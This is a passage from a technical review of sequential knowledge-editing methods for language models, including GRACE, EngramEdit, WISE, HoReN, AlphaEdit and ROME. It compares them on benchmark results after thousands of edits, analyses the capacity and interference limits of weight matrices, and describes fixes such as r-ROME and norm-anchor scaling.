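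The starting radius needs tuning for each model. The default is 75 for a small T5 model, 10 for a larger one, and 1 for BERT and GPT2-XL. Yu and colleagues tested MELO on the three tasks that GRACE's developers had used, and reported that it edited better than earlier methods while using fewer trainable parameters.

### Writing edits into a model's own lookup table

Some recent models have a lookup table, separate from their MLPs, that stores vectors for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Researchers call this conditional memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in such a table. At each position, it looks up the vectors for the n-grams formed by the last two, three and four tokens and averages them with the token's ordinary vector before the first layer.

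Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, use this table to store edits. The method works on batches of 100 edits, in three steps:

1. The model writes four rewordings of each edit's prompt.
2. Gradient descent finds a single vector for each edit that makes the model predict the new object when added to the memory vector at the subject's last token in all five wordings. This is the counterpart of ROME's *v*\*.
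3. EngramEdit works out which n-grams those positions look up and solves for a change to each n-gram's vector, so that the changes for each wording add up to roughly the vector from step 2.

The solution in step 3 is

$$U = (A^TA + \Lambda)^{-1}A^TB$$

where *A* has a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram, with a 1 wherever the wording uses the n-gram. The rows of *B* hold the required changes, and the rows of *U* the changes to write. The diagonal matrix Λ penalizes large changes, most heavily for short and common n-grams, which unrelated text is more likely to contain.

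If every word is one token, "the height of the Space Needle" and "Where is the Space Needle" share the entries for "Space Needle" and "the Space Needle" at the subject's last token, but use different four-token entries. Rewordings help because they cover more of the entries that a future question might use.

EngramEdit stores the changes in a separate list, indexed by the exact tokens, and leaves the pretrained table and all other weights frozen. It is therefore a side-memory editor whose router is an exact text match, with no radius or threshold to set. The match ignores the relation, so any sentence that mentions the Space Needle triggers the two-token entry. If a subject's name has four or more tokens, every question about that subject triggers the same entries. Step 2 includes ROME's penalty on changes to how the model describes the subject. CounterFact's unrelated questions concern other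 subjects, so its locality score is a weak measure of damage to other facts about the edited subject.

Cai and colleagues compared editors on LongCat-Flash-Lite after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, again counting an edit as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one. MoEEdit edits the weights of models that, like LongCat-Flash-Lite, divide their MLPs among several expert networks.

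| Method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the subject's n-gram vectors | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| The same, with four rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit without rewordings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Much of EngramEdit's lead in generalization comes from the rewordings, since they help plain fine-tuning even more. The comparison includes no other codebook or side-matrix editor, and all runs use one model.

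In a longer run, 4,951 of 5,000 CounterFact edits (99.0%) still held at the end. EngramEdit had changed 22,778 n-gram vectors, about 4.6 per fact, and only 285 of them were shared by more than one fact. Of the 433 facts that used a shared vector, 48 failed (about 11%), compared with one of the other 4,567. Those other facts also held on 96.7% of rewordings. The model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability, though each test had only 100 questions and the score for recognizing paraphrases fell more than the rest.

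A parallel run applied 5,000 ZsRE edits. After the first 2,000 edits, 5.3% of the unrelated questions had changed from a right answer to a wrong one, and 0.9% had changed from wrong to right. In a separate run of 2,000 ZsRE edits, the model edited with EngramEdit correctly predicted 97.3% of answer tokens on the original questions and 93.7% on rewordings.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the model used the stored changes. Switching off the vectors tied to a fact, 4.7 on average, reversed 5,228 of 5,850 successful answers, while switching off the same number of other vectors reversed none.

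The edits carry over to some questions that combine several facts. On two-step questions, EngramEdit answered 36.9% correctly when the model wrote out its reasoning, compared with 12.6% for the best alternative. Writing out the reasoning probably helps because the model then names the intermediate subjects, which triggers their entries. Accuracy fell to 15.1% on four-step questions.

### From one row per edit to one shared matrix

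These editors differ mainly in how many edits train the same parameters. The table lists them from least to most sharing, although the order of EngramEdit and MELO depends on how many facts share n-grams and on MELO's batch size.

| Editor | How a query reaches an edit | Which associations share trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | It lies within the radius of the nearest key | Nearby edits with the same answer |
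| EngramEdit | It contains the exact run of tokens | Facts with an n-gram in common |
| MELO | It lies within the nearest cluster, whose nearest key names a block | Edits in the same batch |
| WISE-Retrieve | Its largest Δ exceeds the threshold | Edits in the same side matrix |
| WISE-Merge | Its Δ exceeds the threshold | All edits |
| In-weight editors | Every query uses the edited matrix | All edits and the pretrained facts |

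WISE-Merge writes associations into a matrix, *W*′, that is the same size as the one a single-layer in-weight editor changes. Without WISE-Merge's router, *W*′ would be an ordinary edited matrix.

*Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides an MLP's memory into slots that resemble a codebook's rows. Each row of the input matrix is a key, and the matching column of the output matrix is its value. Every slot contributes to the output in proportion to how strongly the input activates its key. In these terms, GRACE answers an edited question with the value from a single slot that it added for the purpose, while WISE retrains the values of 11,008 slots, and every edit uses all of them. *Locas* itself adds a small extra MLP beside the original, with its output scaled down and no router, and trains it on long books and dialogues rather than on fact edits.

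## How do the two kinds compare after thousands of edits?

Editors should keep more of their edits over a long run when those edits share fewer trained parameters. Published comparisons support this for codebooks, which keep nearly all their edits in most tests. The support is weaker for side matrices, because the best in-weight editors keep more edits than WISE, which uses a side matrix.

### Early evidence of collapse

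In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested ROME and MEMIT by applying CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. The experiment made 1,000 edits with ROME in each of four random samples and 2,000 with MEMIT. It tracked whether new edits worked, whether earlier ones survived, and how well the model did on four standard language tasks, such as classifying sentiment and recognizing paraphrases.

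Models edited with ROME or MEMIT went through two phases. In the first, new ROME edits almost always worked, but the model lost a few earlier edits and its answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse. In the second, the model suddenly lost most of the earlier edits and became hard to edit. The second phase began after as few as 100 ROME edits in one sample and as many as 1,000 in another, and after about 1,400 MEMIT edits.

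The ROME edit that had triggered the collapse also broke a fresh model when it was applied first. Such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as ordinary edits did. MEMIT's triggering edits did not break a fresh model, so its collapse depended on how earlier edits had changed the weights.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-J dates from 2021 and newer in-weight editors keep working through more edits. The experiment also did not include a side-memory editor.

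### WISE's comparison on LLaMA-2-7B

Wang and colleagues introduced WISE and compared both kinds of editor on up to 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. MEMIT-MASS, a version of MEMIT, received the edits as a batch, while the other editors received them in sequence. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | .85 / .80 / .99 | .23 / .22 / .04 | .01 / .01 / .00 |
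| MEMIT | .84 / .81 / .99 | .02 / .02 / .02 | .04 / .04 / .02 |
| MEMIT-MASS | .84 / .81 / .99 | .76 / .68 / .85 | .69 / .65 / .62 |
| GRACE | .99 / .36 / 1.00 | .96 / .15 / 1.00 | .93 / .08 / 1.00 |
| WISE | .98 / .92 / 1.00 | .90 / .81 / 1.00 | .77 / .72 / 1.00 |

After 1,000 edits, ROME and sequential MEMIT had changed nearly every unrelated answer, while GRACE and WISE had changed almost none. GRACE kept most of its edits, but only on the original wording. WISE handled rewordings far better, though it had lost about a fifth of its reliability.

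The editing schedule mattered more than the choice between MEMIT and WISE. Reliability was .65 higher for MEMIT-MASS, which edits in a batch, than for sequential MEMIT, but only .08 higher for WISE than for MEMIT-MASS. Batch editing is an easier task because the editor sees every request in advance. An operator could imitate it by keeping a list of past edits and solving for all of them again from the original weights whenever a new edit arrived, but the computation would grow with the list.

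At 3,000 edits, MEMIT-MASS scored .58 on reliability and .53 on generalization. WISE-Merge averaged .71 over all three measures with a locality of 1.00, which implies that its reliability and generalization averaged about .57. By then, WISE-Merge had almost no advantage on the edits themselves, and its lead came from locality, which had fallen to .47 for MEMIT-MASS. GRACE still scored .96 on reliability, but only .03 on generalization.

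A high score on ZsRE doesn't show that the model will use the new fact elsewhere. In the 2024 study of ROME and MEMIT, GPT2-XL failed to give an edited answer about 70% of the time when the prompt was a sentence to complete instead of a question. After one ROME edit to make Martha Neumark's birth year 1904, the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

### HoReN's run of 50,000 edits

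Fang and colleagues ran a much longer test to evaluate HoReN, a codebook editor that matches queries to keys by direction instead of distance. They drew 50,000 edits from a pool of 75,658 ZsRE-style records and applied them to LLaMA-3.1-8B in a single stream. They also tested several rival editors, with results tabulated up to 10,000 edits. One was UltraEdit, an in-weight editor that computes each update from the model's internal vectors and a gradient, without an optimization loop.

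Their overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures:

$$\text{OP} = (\text{Rel.} \times \text{Gen.} \times \text{Loc.})^{1/3}$$

Wang and colleagues used the ordinary average, which falls less than the overall score when one of an editor's scores is very low. After 10,000 edits, for example, GRACE's ordinary average was .68 and UltraEdit's was .71, but their overall scores were .38 and .67.

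| Method | Overall, 1,000 edits | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Rel. / Gen. / Loc. at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | .87 | .82 | .10 | .08 | .21 / .17 / .02 |
| UltraEdit | .74 | .73 | .69 | .67 | .86 / .84 / .42 |
| WISE | .71 | .61 | .52 | .51 | .37 / .36 / .98 |
| GRACE | .37 | .37 | .37 | .38 | .99 / .06 / 1.00 |
| HoReN | .97 | .97 | .96 | .96 | .99 / .92 / .96 |

ROME had fallen to .03 by 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit's reliability dropped from .95 to .18 between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, and its locality dropped from .65 to .03. UltraEdit and WISE both declined slowly. UltraEdit kept its edits but damaged unrelated answers. WISE protected unrelated answers, but on the original wording it retained less than half as much as UltraEdit, even though UltraEdit wrote every edit into the model's own weights.

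HoReN's overall score stayed at .93 or above through 50,000 edits. Its reliability stayed above .99 and its generalization above .91, while its locality fell gradually from 1.00 to .89.

The test has some weaknesses as a comparison:

- Fang and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, with one random seed. They used each rival's published settings, but tuned HoReN's matching threshold and the share of prompt tokens it averages for each model.
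- Their settings list a batch size of 1,024 for UltraEdit. If it received edits in groups that large, it had an easier task than an editor that takes them one at a time.
- AlphaEdit and UltraEdit were too slow to run past 1,000 edits on the other models, so this test shows AlphaEdit's collapse on only one model.

Results on other models also limit what we can conclude about side memories from the table. On a 32-billion-parameter model, GRACE's reliability was only .43 after 10,000 edits, but it had been only .46 after 100, so most of the failed edits had probably never worked. WISE's locality after 10,000 edits was .76 on Qwen2.5-7B and .12 on GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B is unusual because Fang and colleagues placed the edits in an attention layer instead of an MLP.

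### A benchmark with closer neighbours

The locality scores above come from unrelated ZsRE questions, which are an easy test. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark that Thede and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and its locality questions are about the edited subject but a different, related relation. If an edit changes where a person works, a locality question might ask where that person studied.

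Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and HoReN on WikiBigEdit, again with LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Method | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | WikiBigEdit, 1,000 edits | WikiBigEdit, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | .97 / .92 / .74 | .80 / .62 / .19 | .80 / .65 / .17 |
| HoReN | .99 / .93 / .99 | .99 / .75 / .65 | .99 / .75 / .63 |

After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit had changed about four in five of the answers to related questions. HoReN had changed about a third, although it had changed almost none of the answers to unrelated ZsRE questions. Its frozen weights still held the right answers, so HoReN must have matched some related questions to an edit by mistake.

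They also ran GRACE and WISE on both datasets with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but reported no locality scores. After 1,000 WikiBigEdit edits, GRACE scored .63 on reliability and .07 on generalization, while WISE scored .47 and .38.

### A comparison from the in-weight side

Wang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues were both promoting side-memory editors, while Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) were promoting an in-weight editor in *LOKI*. LOKI chooses which layers to change for each edit and restricts each update to directions that the layer's output matrix ignores. The team applied up to 1,000 ZsRE edits, one at a time.

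Both they and Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results after 1,000 edits can be compared directly:

| Method | Fang and colleagues | Eskandar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | .02 / .02 / .00 | .03 / .03 / .02 |
| AlphaEdit | .98 / .92 / .78 | .76 / .88 / .65 |
| UltraEdit | .87 / .85 / .54 | not run |
| LOKI | not run | .91 / .87 / .88 |
| WISE | .55 / .54 / .99 | .54 / .53 / .99 |
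| GRACE | .99 / .02 / 1.00 | 1.00 / .37 / 1.00 |
| HoReN | .99 / .84 / 1.00 | not run |

The two groups' results for ROME and WISE agree closely, which makes it less likely that either group mishandled WISE to make its own method look better. Their results for AlphaEdit disagree. Eskandar and colleagues' figures for it are odd because the model did better on reworded questions than on the ones used to edit it.

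The larger disagreement is about how well GRACE handles rewordings (.37 or .02), and it may come from the scoring. When a rewording matches no row, GRACE gives the unedited model's answer, which is sometimes right or partly right. Wang and colleagues scored the unedited LLaMA-2-7B at .36 on ZsRE. In Eskandar and colleagues' test, Defer, the imitation of SERAC, scored .31 on both edits and rewordings with perfect locality, as if it had changed nothing. So most of GRACE's .37 could be credit that the unedited model would also have earned. Fang and colleagues scored the model's freely generated answers, which may give less credit for the same behaviour.

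Eskandar and colleagues also report results on Mistral-7B, but their figures for ROME, MEMIT and GRACE all match those of Wang and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent check.

Longer answers changed the ranking. Eskandar and colleagues applied 600 edits from the biography dataset used in the original GRACE experiments and measured perplexity on the edited sentences (lower is better).

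| Method | Perplexity on edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 2.02 | .45 |
| AlphaEdit | 9,040 | .05 |
| LOKI | 1.14 | .85 |
| WISE | 263 | .99 |
| GRACE | 75.4 | 1.00 |

GRACE kept its perfect locality but retained the sentences far less well than even plain fine-tuning did. Wang and colleagues had reported much lower perplexities on LLaMA-2-7B after 600 such edits, 9.3 for GRACE and 3.1 for WISE, so results on long answers vary widely with the model and settings. GRACE's near-perfect reliability on ZsRE applies to answers of a few words.

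In Eskandar and colleagues' ZsRE test with Llama-3, reliability after 1,000 edits ranged from .00 (MEMIT) to .91 (LOKI) among the in-weight editors, and from .31 (Defer) to 1.00 (GRACE) among the side memories. An editor's family is therefore a poor predictor of how many edits it will keep. It better predicts locality on unrelated questions, where GRACE and WISE scored at least .99 and no in-weight editor scored above .88. LOKI's locality was .96 at 100 edits and had fallen by 1,000, and a test that stops there can't rule out a later collapse like AlphaEdit's, which came only after 2,000 edits.

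## What is the case that the weights run out of room?

AlphaEdit behaves somewhat as if the weights run out of room. It keeps most of its edits through the first 2,000, then loses most of them within the next few thousand. Linear algebra gives a reason to expect something like this, because a matrix can store only a limited number of independent associations. For a single MLP matrix, estimates of that number range from about ten thousand to more than a million, depending on what counts as storing an association.

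### The rank bound

The output matrix *W* of an MLP has *d* columns, one for each entry in a key. In LLaMA-2-7B, *d* is 11,008. Suppose an editor needs *W* to return a chosen value for each of *n* keys. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix does this exactly, whatever the values are. But a space with *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* linearly independent keys. Any further key *k* is a weighted sum of those already stored, so its value is fixed by theirs, as happened once the small example matrix held three keys:

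$$k = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i k_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wk = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i\,Wk_i$$

The matrix already holds the pretrained model's associations when editing starts, which makes the bound look much tighter. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, the matrix that describes which directions the pretrained keys occupy, typically has full rank. The pretrained keys therefore span the whole space, so an editor that had to preserve all their values exactly could not change *W* at all, even for the first edit.

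That standard is too strict. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL succeeds and lowers the score on neighbouring subjects by less than three points, so models evidently tolerate small changes to stored values. Full rank is also easy to reach. ROME's estimate uses 100,000 keys, and a sample that much larger than *d* will almost always span every direction, including many in which the keys have only tiny components.

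### Running out of unprotected directions

AlphaEdit writes its edits into those barely used directions. According to *FisherEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit treats a direction as occupied if the corresponding eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, which measures how heavily the pretrained keys use that direction, is above a threshold. Its updates have the form Δ*P*, where the projection *P* removes the occupied part of any key before Δ acts on it.

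The small matrix from the worked example shows how this helps. Suppose the editor protects Pike Place Market, with key (1, 0, 0), and the subject with key (0, 1, 0). Only the direction (0, 0, 1) is left. The Space Needle's key, (1, 0, 1), has a part in that direction, so the editor can write the whole change through the third column:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

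The Space Needle now returns (4, 2), as required, and both protected subjects keep their old values. If the editor then protects the Space Needle as well, no free direction is left, so the next edit is impossible.

In *ROSE*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the general limit that only the zero update remains once a projection method's protected directions reach full rank. The ROSE editor works on models that take images as well as text, and it protects up to two new directions per edit, one for each kind of input. At that rate, it would need at least 5,504 edits to use up 11,008 dimensions, and Song and colleagues tested it on 1,000. For longer runs, they suggest compressing the record of past keys and protecting only its main directions, which frees some room but leaves the rest without full protection. ROSE writes to a routed copy of the matrix instead of *W* itself, so the limit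 is not confined to the original weights.

Editing can run into trouble well before the free directions run out. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection shrinks an edit's effect when its key lies largely in protected directions. An editor can compensate with a larger update. If only a tenth of a key's length lies in the free directions, the update must be ten times as large to return the same value. The larger update does more damage wherever the protection is imperfect, as it is in AlphaEdit, whose free directions are only nearly empty. Liu, Liu and Li found that the total change to the pretrained values kept growing over 2,000 edits under AlphaEdit and often exceeded the change under MEMIT.

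In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) suggest that this kind of saturation explains AlphaEdit's decline. They applied up to 10,000 CounterFact edits to four models. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the new object was more probable than the old one. Guessing would score about 50.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
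| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models fell to chance by 5,000 edits, which fits the idea of a shared limit, but GPT-J's recovery in the last column does not. If 5,000 edits had used up GPT-J's free directions, the same matrices could not have held nearly all of 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error. The error may instead be in the dip, because Liu, Liu and Li also ran AlphaEdit on GPT-J and recorded 95.9% at 5,000 edits and 82.6% at 10,000. They made one edit at a time and required the new object to be the most probable of all answers.

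AlphaEdit collapsed in the BetaEdit paper's run on Llama-3-8B, scoring zero at 5,000 edits. BetaEdit recomputes its projection every 1,000 edits to include past edits, so it protects more directions than AlphaEdit and should run out of room sooner. But it kept 89.0% of 5,000 edits and 73.2% of 10,000. BetaEdit also penalizes changes to the pretrained values, so the two editors differ in more than their projections. Even so, its results show that AlphaEdit had not exhausted the capacity of the weights by 5,000 edits.

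### How interference adds up

The other route to saturation does not depend on protected directions. ROME adds one term to *W* for each edit, and Hu and colleagues worked out what the terms do together. After *n* edits, the value returned for an old key *k*ⱼ has shifted by

$$W_n k_j - W_0 k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the key of the *i*-th edit, *v*ᵢ is its new value, and δᵢ is the change the edit had to make. The coefficient *p*ᵢⱼ comes from the rule for a single edit, with *k*ᵢ as the edited key and *k*ⱼ as the other key. It was ½ for the Space Needle and Pike Place Market. If *k*ⱼ belongs to an earlier edit, the sum covers only the edits after it, so the first edit receives the most interference and the last receives none.

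The coefficient measures the overlap between two keys after whitening, which rescales the space so that the keys spread equally in every direction. It is 0 if the whitened keys are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. It can differ depending on which key the editor changes. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, the coefficient for the keys of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky is 0.98 when the editor changes one key and 0.87 when it changes the other.

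Hu and colleagues attribute the overlaps to superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has dimensions. Only *d* vectors can all be at right angles to one another in *d* dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. If a model stores its facts along these nearly perpendicular directions, *p* is rarely exactly zero, and almost every edit slightly shifts almost every other value. Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference accumulates linearly until the model fails.

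A rough calculation shows how fast it might grow. If the whitened keys are random unit vectors, each overlap averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*d*, or about 0.0095 for *d* = 11,008. The terms in the sum partly cancel, and the typical total is

$$\text{typical shift} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \times \text{the size of one edit's change}$$

| Edits | Typical shift in an old value, as a share of one edit's change |
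|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 |
| 11,008 | 1.00 |

By the time the number of edits equals the number of dimensions, interference has moved a typical old value as far as a deliberate edit would have. The estimate makes several assumptions:

- The edits must overlap with the old key independently of one another and of the changes they make. Otherwise, the terms may not cancel. With an average overlap of only 0.001 and changes that all point the same way, 1,000 edits would shift an old value by one full change, and the shift would grow in proportion to *n*, as Hu and colleagues say.
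- All changes must be the same size, although they may grow as edits enlarge *W*.
- *C* must stay at its original value, so that no edit takes account of the ones before it.
- The keys must be random. Real keys are not, and this assumption probably matters most.

### What Hu and colleagues measured

Hu and colleagues measured real overlaps using 128 facts that all 11 of their models could complete correctly. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families, plus GPT-J, and ranged from GPT2-Small to a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. In every layer, the researchers took the key at the subject's last token and computed *p* for every pair of facts.

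Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were close to zero, but the distribution had a heavy tail, with a few overlaps far larger than random keys would produce. Larger models had more overlaps close to zero. They take this to mean that a model with more capacity stores facts with less superposition.

Their lists of the 20 largest overlaps in the first layer show that the tail itself does not shrink:

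| Model | Overlaps of 0.9 or more | 20th-largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 8 | 0.61 |
| GPT2-Medium | 10 | 0.53 |
| GPT2-Large | 11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 0.07 |

In GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 ordered pairs, or about one in 1,160, have an overlap of 1.00, and the next largest overlap is 0.13. If edits collided with old keys at that rate and the other overlaps were random, the root-mean-square shift after 1,000 edits would be about 0.98 instead of 0.30. The damage would also be very uneven, because about 42% of the old keys would have had no collision, while others would have lost their values completely.

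Some of the colliding pairs are odd, such as Mac OS X 10.1 with Windows 8.1, and the French actor Pierre Trabaud with the French writer Patrick Rambaud. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to the paired facts being closely related. A simpler explanation is that the names end the same way, and the key comes from the last token. In GPT-J's first layer, the MLP receives the token's vector before attention has added any context, so two subjects with the same last token have exactly the same key. Editors write to later layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), where the vector also reflects the earlier words in the name, so collisions are probably less common there than this rate suggests.

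The measurements also don't show that the models had run out of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 128 keys could all be at right angles to one another. Some keys probably overlap because the model computes similar keys for similar names, which it might do even if the matrix were nearly empty.

Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J with ROME and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell until the model forgot them. This confirms that interference accumulates under ROME, which does not account for earlier edits.

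### Capacity when the right answer only has to rank first

The rank bound applies to exact values, but a language model only needs the right token to score higher than the others. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied how many associations a matrix can store by that weaker standard. They gave every input and answer its own random vector. The matrix multiplies the input's vector, and the prediction is the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

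Nichani and colleagues proved that a *d* × *d* matrix can store roughly *d*² associations in this way, up to logarithmic factors, so capacity grows with the number of weights, not the number of columns. A simple matrix that achieves this is the sum, over all associations, of the outer product of the answer's vector and the input's vector. When they trained matrices of different sizes, the largest set of associations that a matrix could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew at about the predicted rate.

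Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large *d*:

$$d^2 = 2\,n \log n$$

Some matrix ranks every right answer first if there are fewer associations than this, and no matrix does if there are more. If the right answer's score is about 1, each wrong answer's score is random, with a spread of about √*n*/*d*. The largest of *n* such scores is about √(2 log *n*) times the spread, and the limit is where the largest wrong score reaches 1. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2026) reaches the same threshold with methods from statistical physics, using a simplified model in which each input competes with its own separate set of answers.

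For *d* = 4,096, the formula gives about 630,000 associations, compared with 4,096 under the rank bound. The output matrix in LLaMA-2-7B is not square, but substituting its 45 million weights for *d*² would give a limit of about 1.6 million.

The interference estimate is less alarming than it looks, for the same reason. After 11,008 edits, an old value has typically moved as far as one edit would move it, but in a random direction among 4,096 output dimensions. Only the part of the shift that points towards a wrong answer can change the ranking. For any one wrong answer, that part is typically 1/64 of the shift's length, and the largest among 11,000 wrong answers is about 0.07, so a right answer with a score of 1 still ranks first by a wide margin.

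These results assume favourable conditions, in which the keys and answers are random and each answer belongs to only one key. Nichani and colleagues warn that a matrix's capacity can be as low as *d* when many keys share an answer. Real facts often share answers, since millions of people have French as their native language, and the edits in CounterFact also reuse languages and cities. The real limit could therefore be much closer to 11,008 than to a million. The theory also counts every association in the matrix, and nobody knows how many were stored during pretraining.

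### From interference to a full matrix

Superposition guarantees that a simple update rule will cause interference, but it doesn't determine the weights' capacity. *p* describes how ROME's update affects a pair of keys, and another update can affect the same pair differently. Solving for a set of edits jointly removes all interference among them if their keys are linearly independent, even if the overlaps are large.

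Separating overlapping keys takes a larger update. Suppose two keys of equal length have an overlap of *c*, and the editor must change the value of one without changing the other's. The smallest update that does this is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large as it would be without the second key. The factor is 1.15 for an overlap of 0.5 and about 5 for an overlap of 0.98. At an overlap of 1 the two keys are the same, and no update can separate them, however much room the matrix has left.

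The update rule matters in the capacity results too. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the simple sum used by Nichani and colleagues works for *n* associations when *d*² is more than 8*n* log *n*. A matrix that also corrects the sum's mistakes works when *d*² is more than 2*n* log *n*. For *d* = 4,096, this guarantees about 170,000 associations for the simple sum and 630,000 for the corrected matrix, although the sum may do better than its guarantee.

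Interference with pretrained facts is harder to remove, because an editor has no list of them and must estimate the directions they use. The strongest version of the saturation argument, that pretraining itself filled or nearly filled the matrix, is therefore still possible. AlphaEdit has collapsed on Llama-3-8B by 5,000 edits. Under the ranking limit, that many edits would take up less than 1% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so saturation could explain the collapse only if pretraining had already filled more than 99% of it. Under the rank bound, they would use almost half of a matrix with 11,008 columns, and saturation would be much more plausible.

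## Do in-weight editors fail because of how the updates are computed?

An editor can ruin a weight matrix that still has plenty of room for more edits if its updates are too large or don't account for earlier edits. Much of the recorded collapse seems to have happened this way. The best evidence is that when researchers changed only how an editor computes its updates, the same model held many more edits.

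### A fault in ROME's code

A single ROME edit could be enough to break GPT-J, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced such failures to the published code. ROME's formula uses the subject's key in three places: the gap between the old and new values, the row vector that multiplies the gap, and the denominator. The code mixed two versions of that key, the one averaged over random prefixes (*k̄*) and the one from the bare prompt (*k*):

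$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T k}$$

The edit succeeds, because the edited matrix still returns *v*\* for *k*. But the denominator can now be close to zero, which makes the update very large. This happens when the two keys are almost at right angles after the rescaling by *C*.

Suppose the averaged key for the Space Needle is (1, 0, 1), as before, the bare-prompt key is (1, 0, −0.9), and *C* is the identity matrix. The denominator is then 0.1 instead of 2, so the code adds 39 to two entries of the matrix and 20 to two others, while the correct formula adds 1 to each of the four. The value for Pike Place Market changes from (1, 0) to (40, 20).

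The repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, which keeps the denominator well above zero for any ordinary key. With this change, Gupta and colleagues no longer saw the sudden collapse in long runs. Some of the near-zero ROME scores in later comparisons may be due to the fault in the original code, if the researchers used that version.

The fault doesn't explain MEMIT's collapse, which depended on what earlier edits had done to the weights.

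### Weights that grow with every edit

Liu, Zhu and colleagues identify one way in which earlier edits can do this. They measure the size of *W* by its squared norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries. For ROME's basic update with *C* set to the identity, they prove that edit *n* changes the squared norm by a simple amount:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_n^{new}\|^2 - \|v_n^{old}\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}$$

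Here *v*ₙ^old and *v*ₙ^new are the values that the matrix returns for the key before and after the edit. In the Space Needle example, the squared norm starts at 6. The squared lengths are 4 for the old value (2, 0), 20 for the new value (4, 2), and 2 for the key, so the squared norm rises by (20 − 4)/2 = 8 to 14, which matches the edited matrix. The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

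The new value also tends to be longer when the matrix is larger. An editor finds it by starting from the value that *W* currently returns and adding a correction until the model predicts the new object. A larger *W* returns a longer starting value, which tends to make the sum longer too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran MEMIT on Llama-3 and GPT-J and found that the squared lengths of both the starting and new values rose roughly linearly with the squared norm of *W*, and that the squared length of the new value rose faster. The lengths of the keys hardly changed.

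Substituted into the lemma, these fits imply that each edit multiplies the squared norm, on average, by a factor slightly above 1, so the growth is exponential. With a factor of 1.001, 1,000 edits would multiply the squared norm by 2.7 and 5,000 edits by about 150. The measured norms did grow roughly exponentially, although the steeper line was observed in these models and nobody has derived it from the method.

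The repair takes one line of code. Before editing starts, the operator runs trial edits on 1,000 facts with the original model and records the typical length of the new values, *τ*, which was about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B. Every later edit rescales its new value to that length:

$$v^{new} \leftarrow \frac{\tau}{\|v^{new}\|}\,v^{new}$$

If the weights have grown so much that the old value is longer than *τ*, the numerator in the lemma is negative and the edit shrinks the matrix. The squared norm then settles at a finite level. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this norm-anchor scaling.

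The test covered all of CounterFact and ZsRE, one edit at a time. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality as percentages for Llama-3-8B. As before, guessing scores about 50% on CounterFact.

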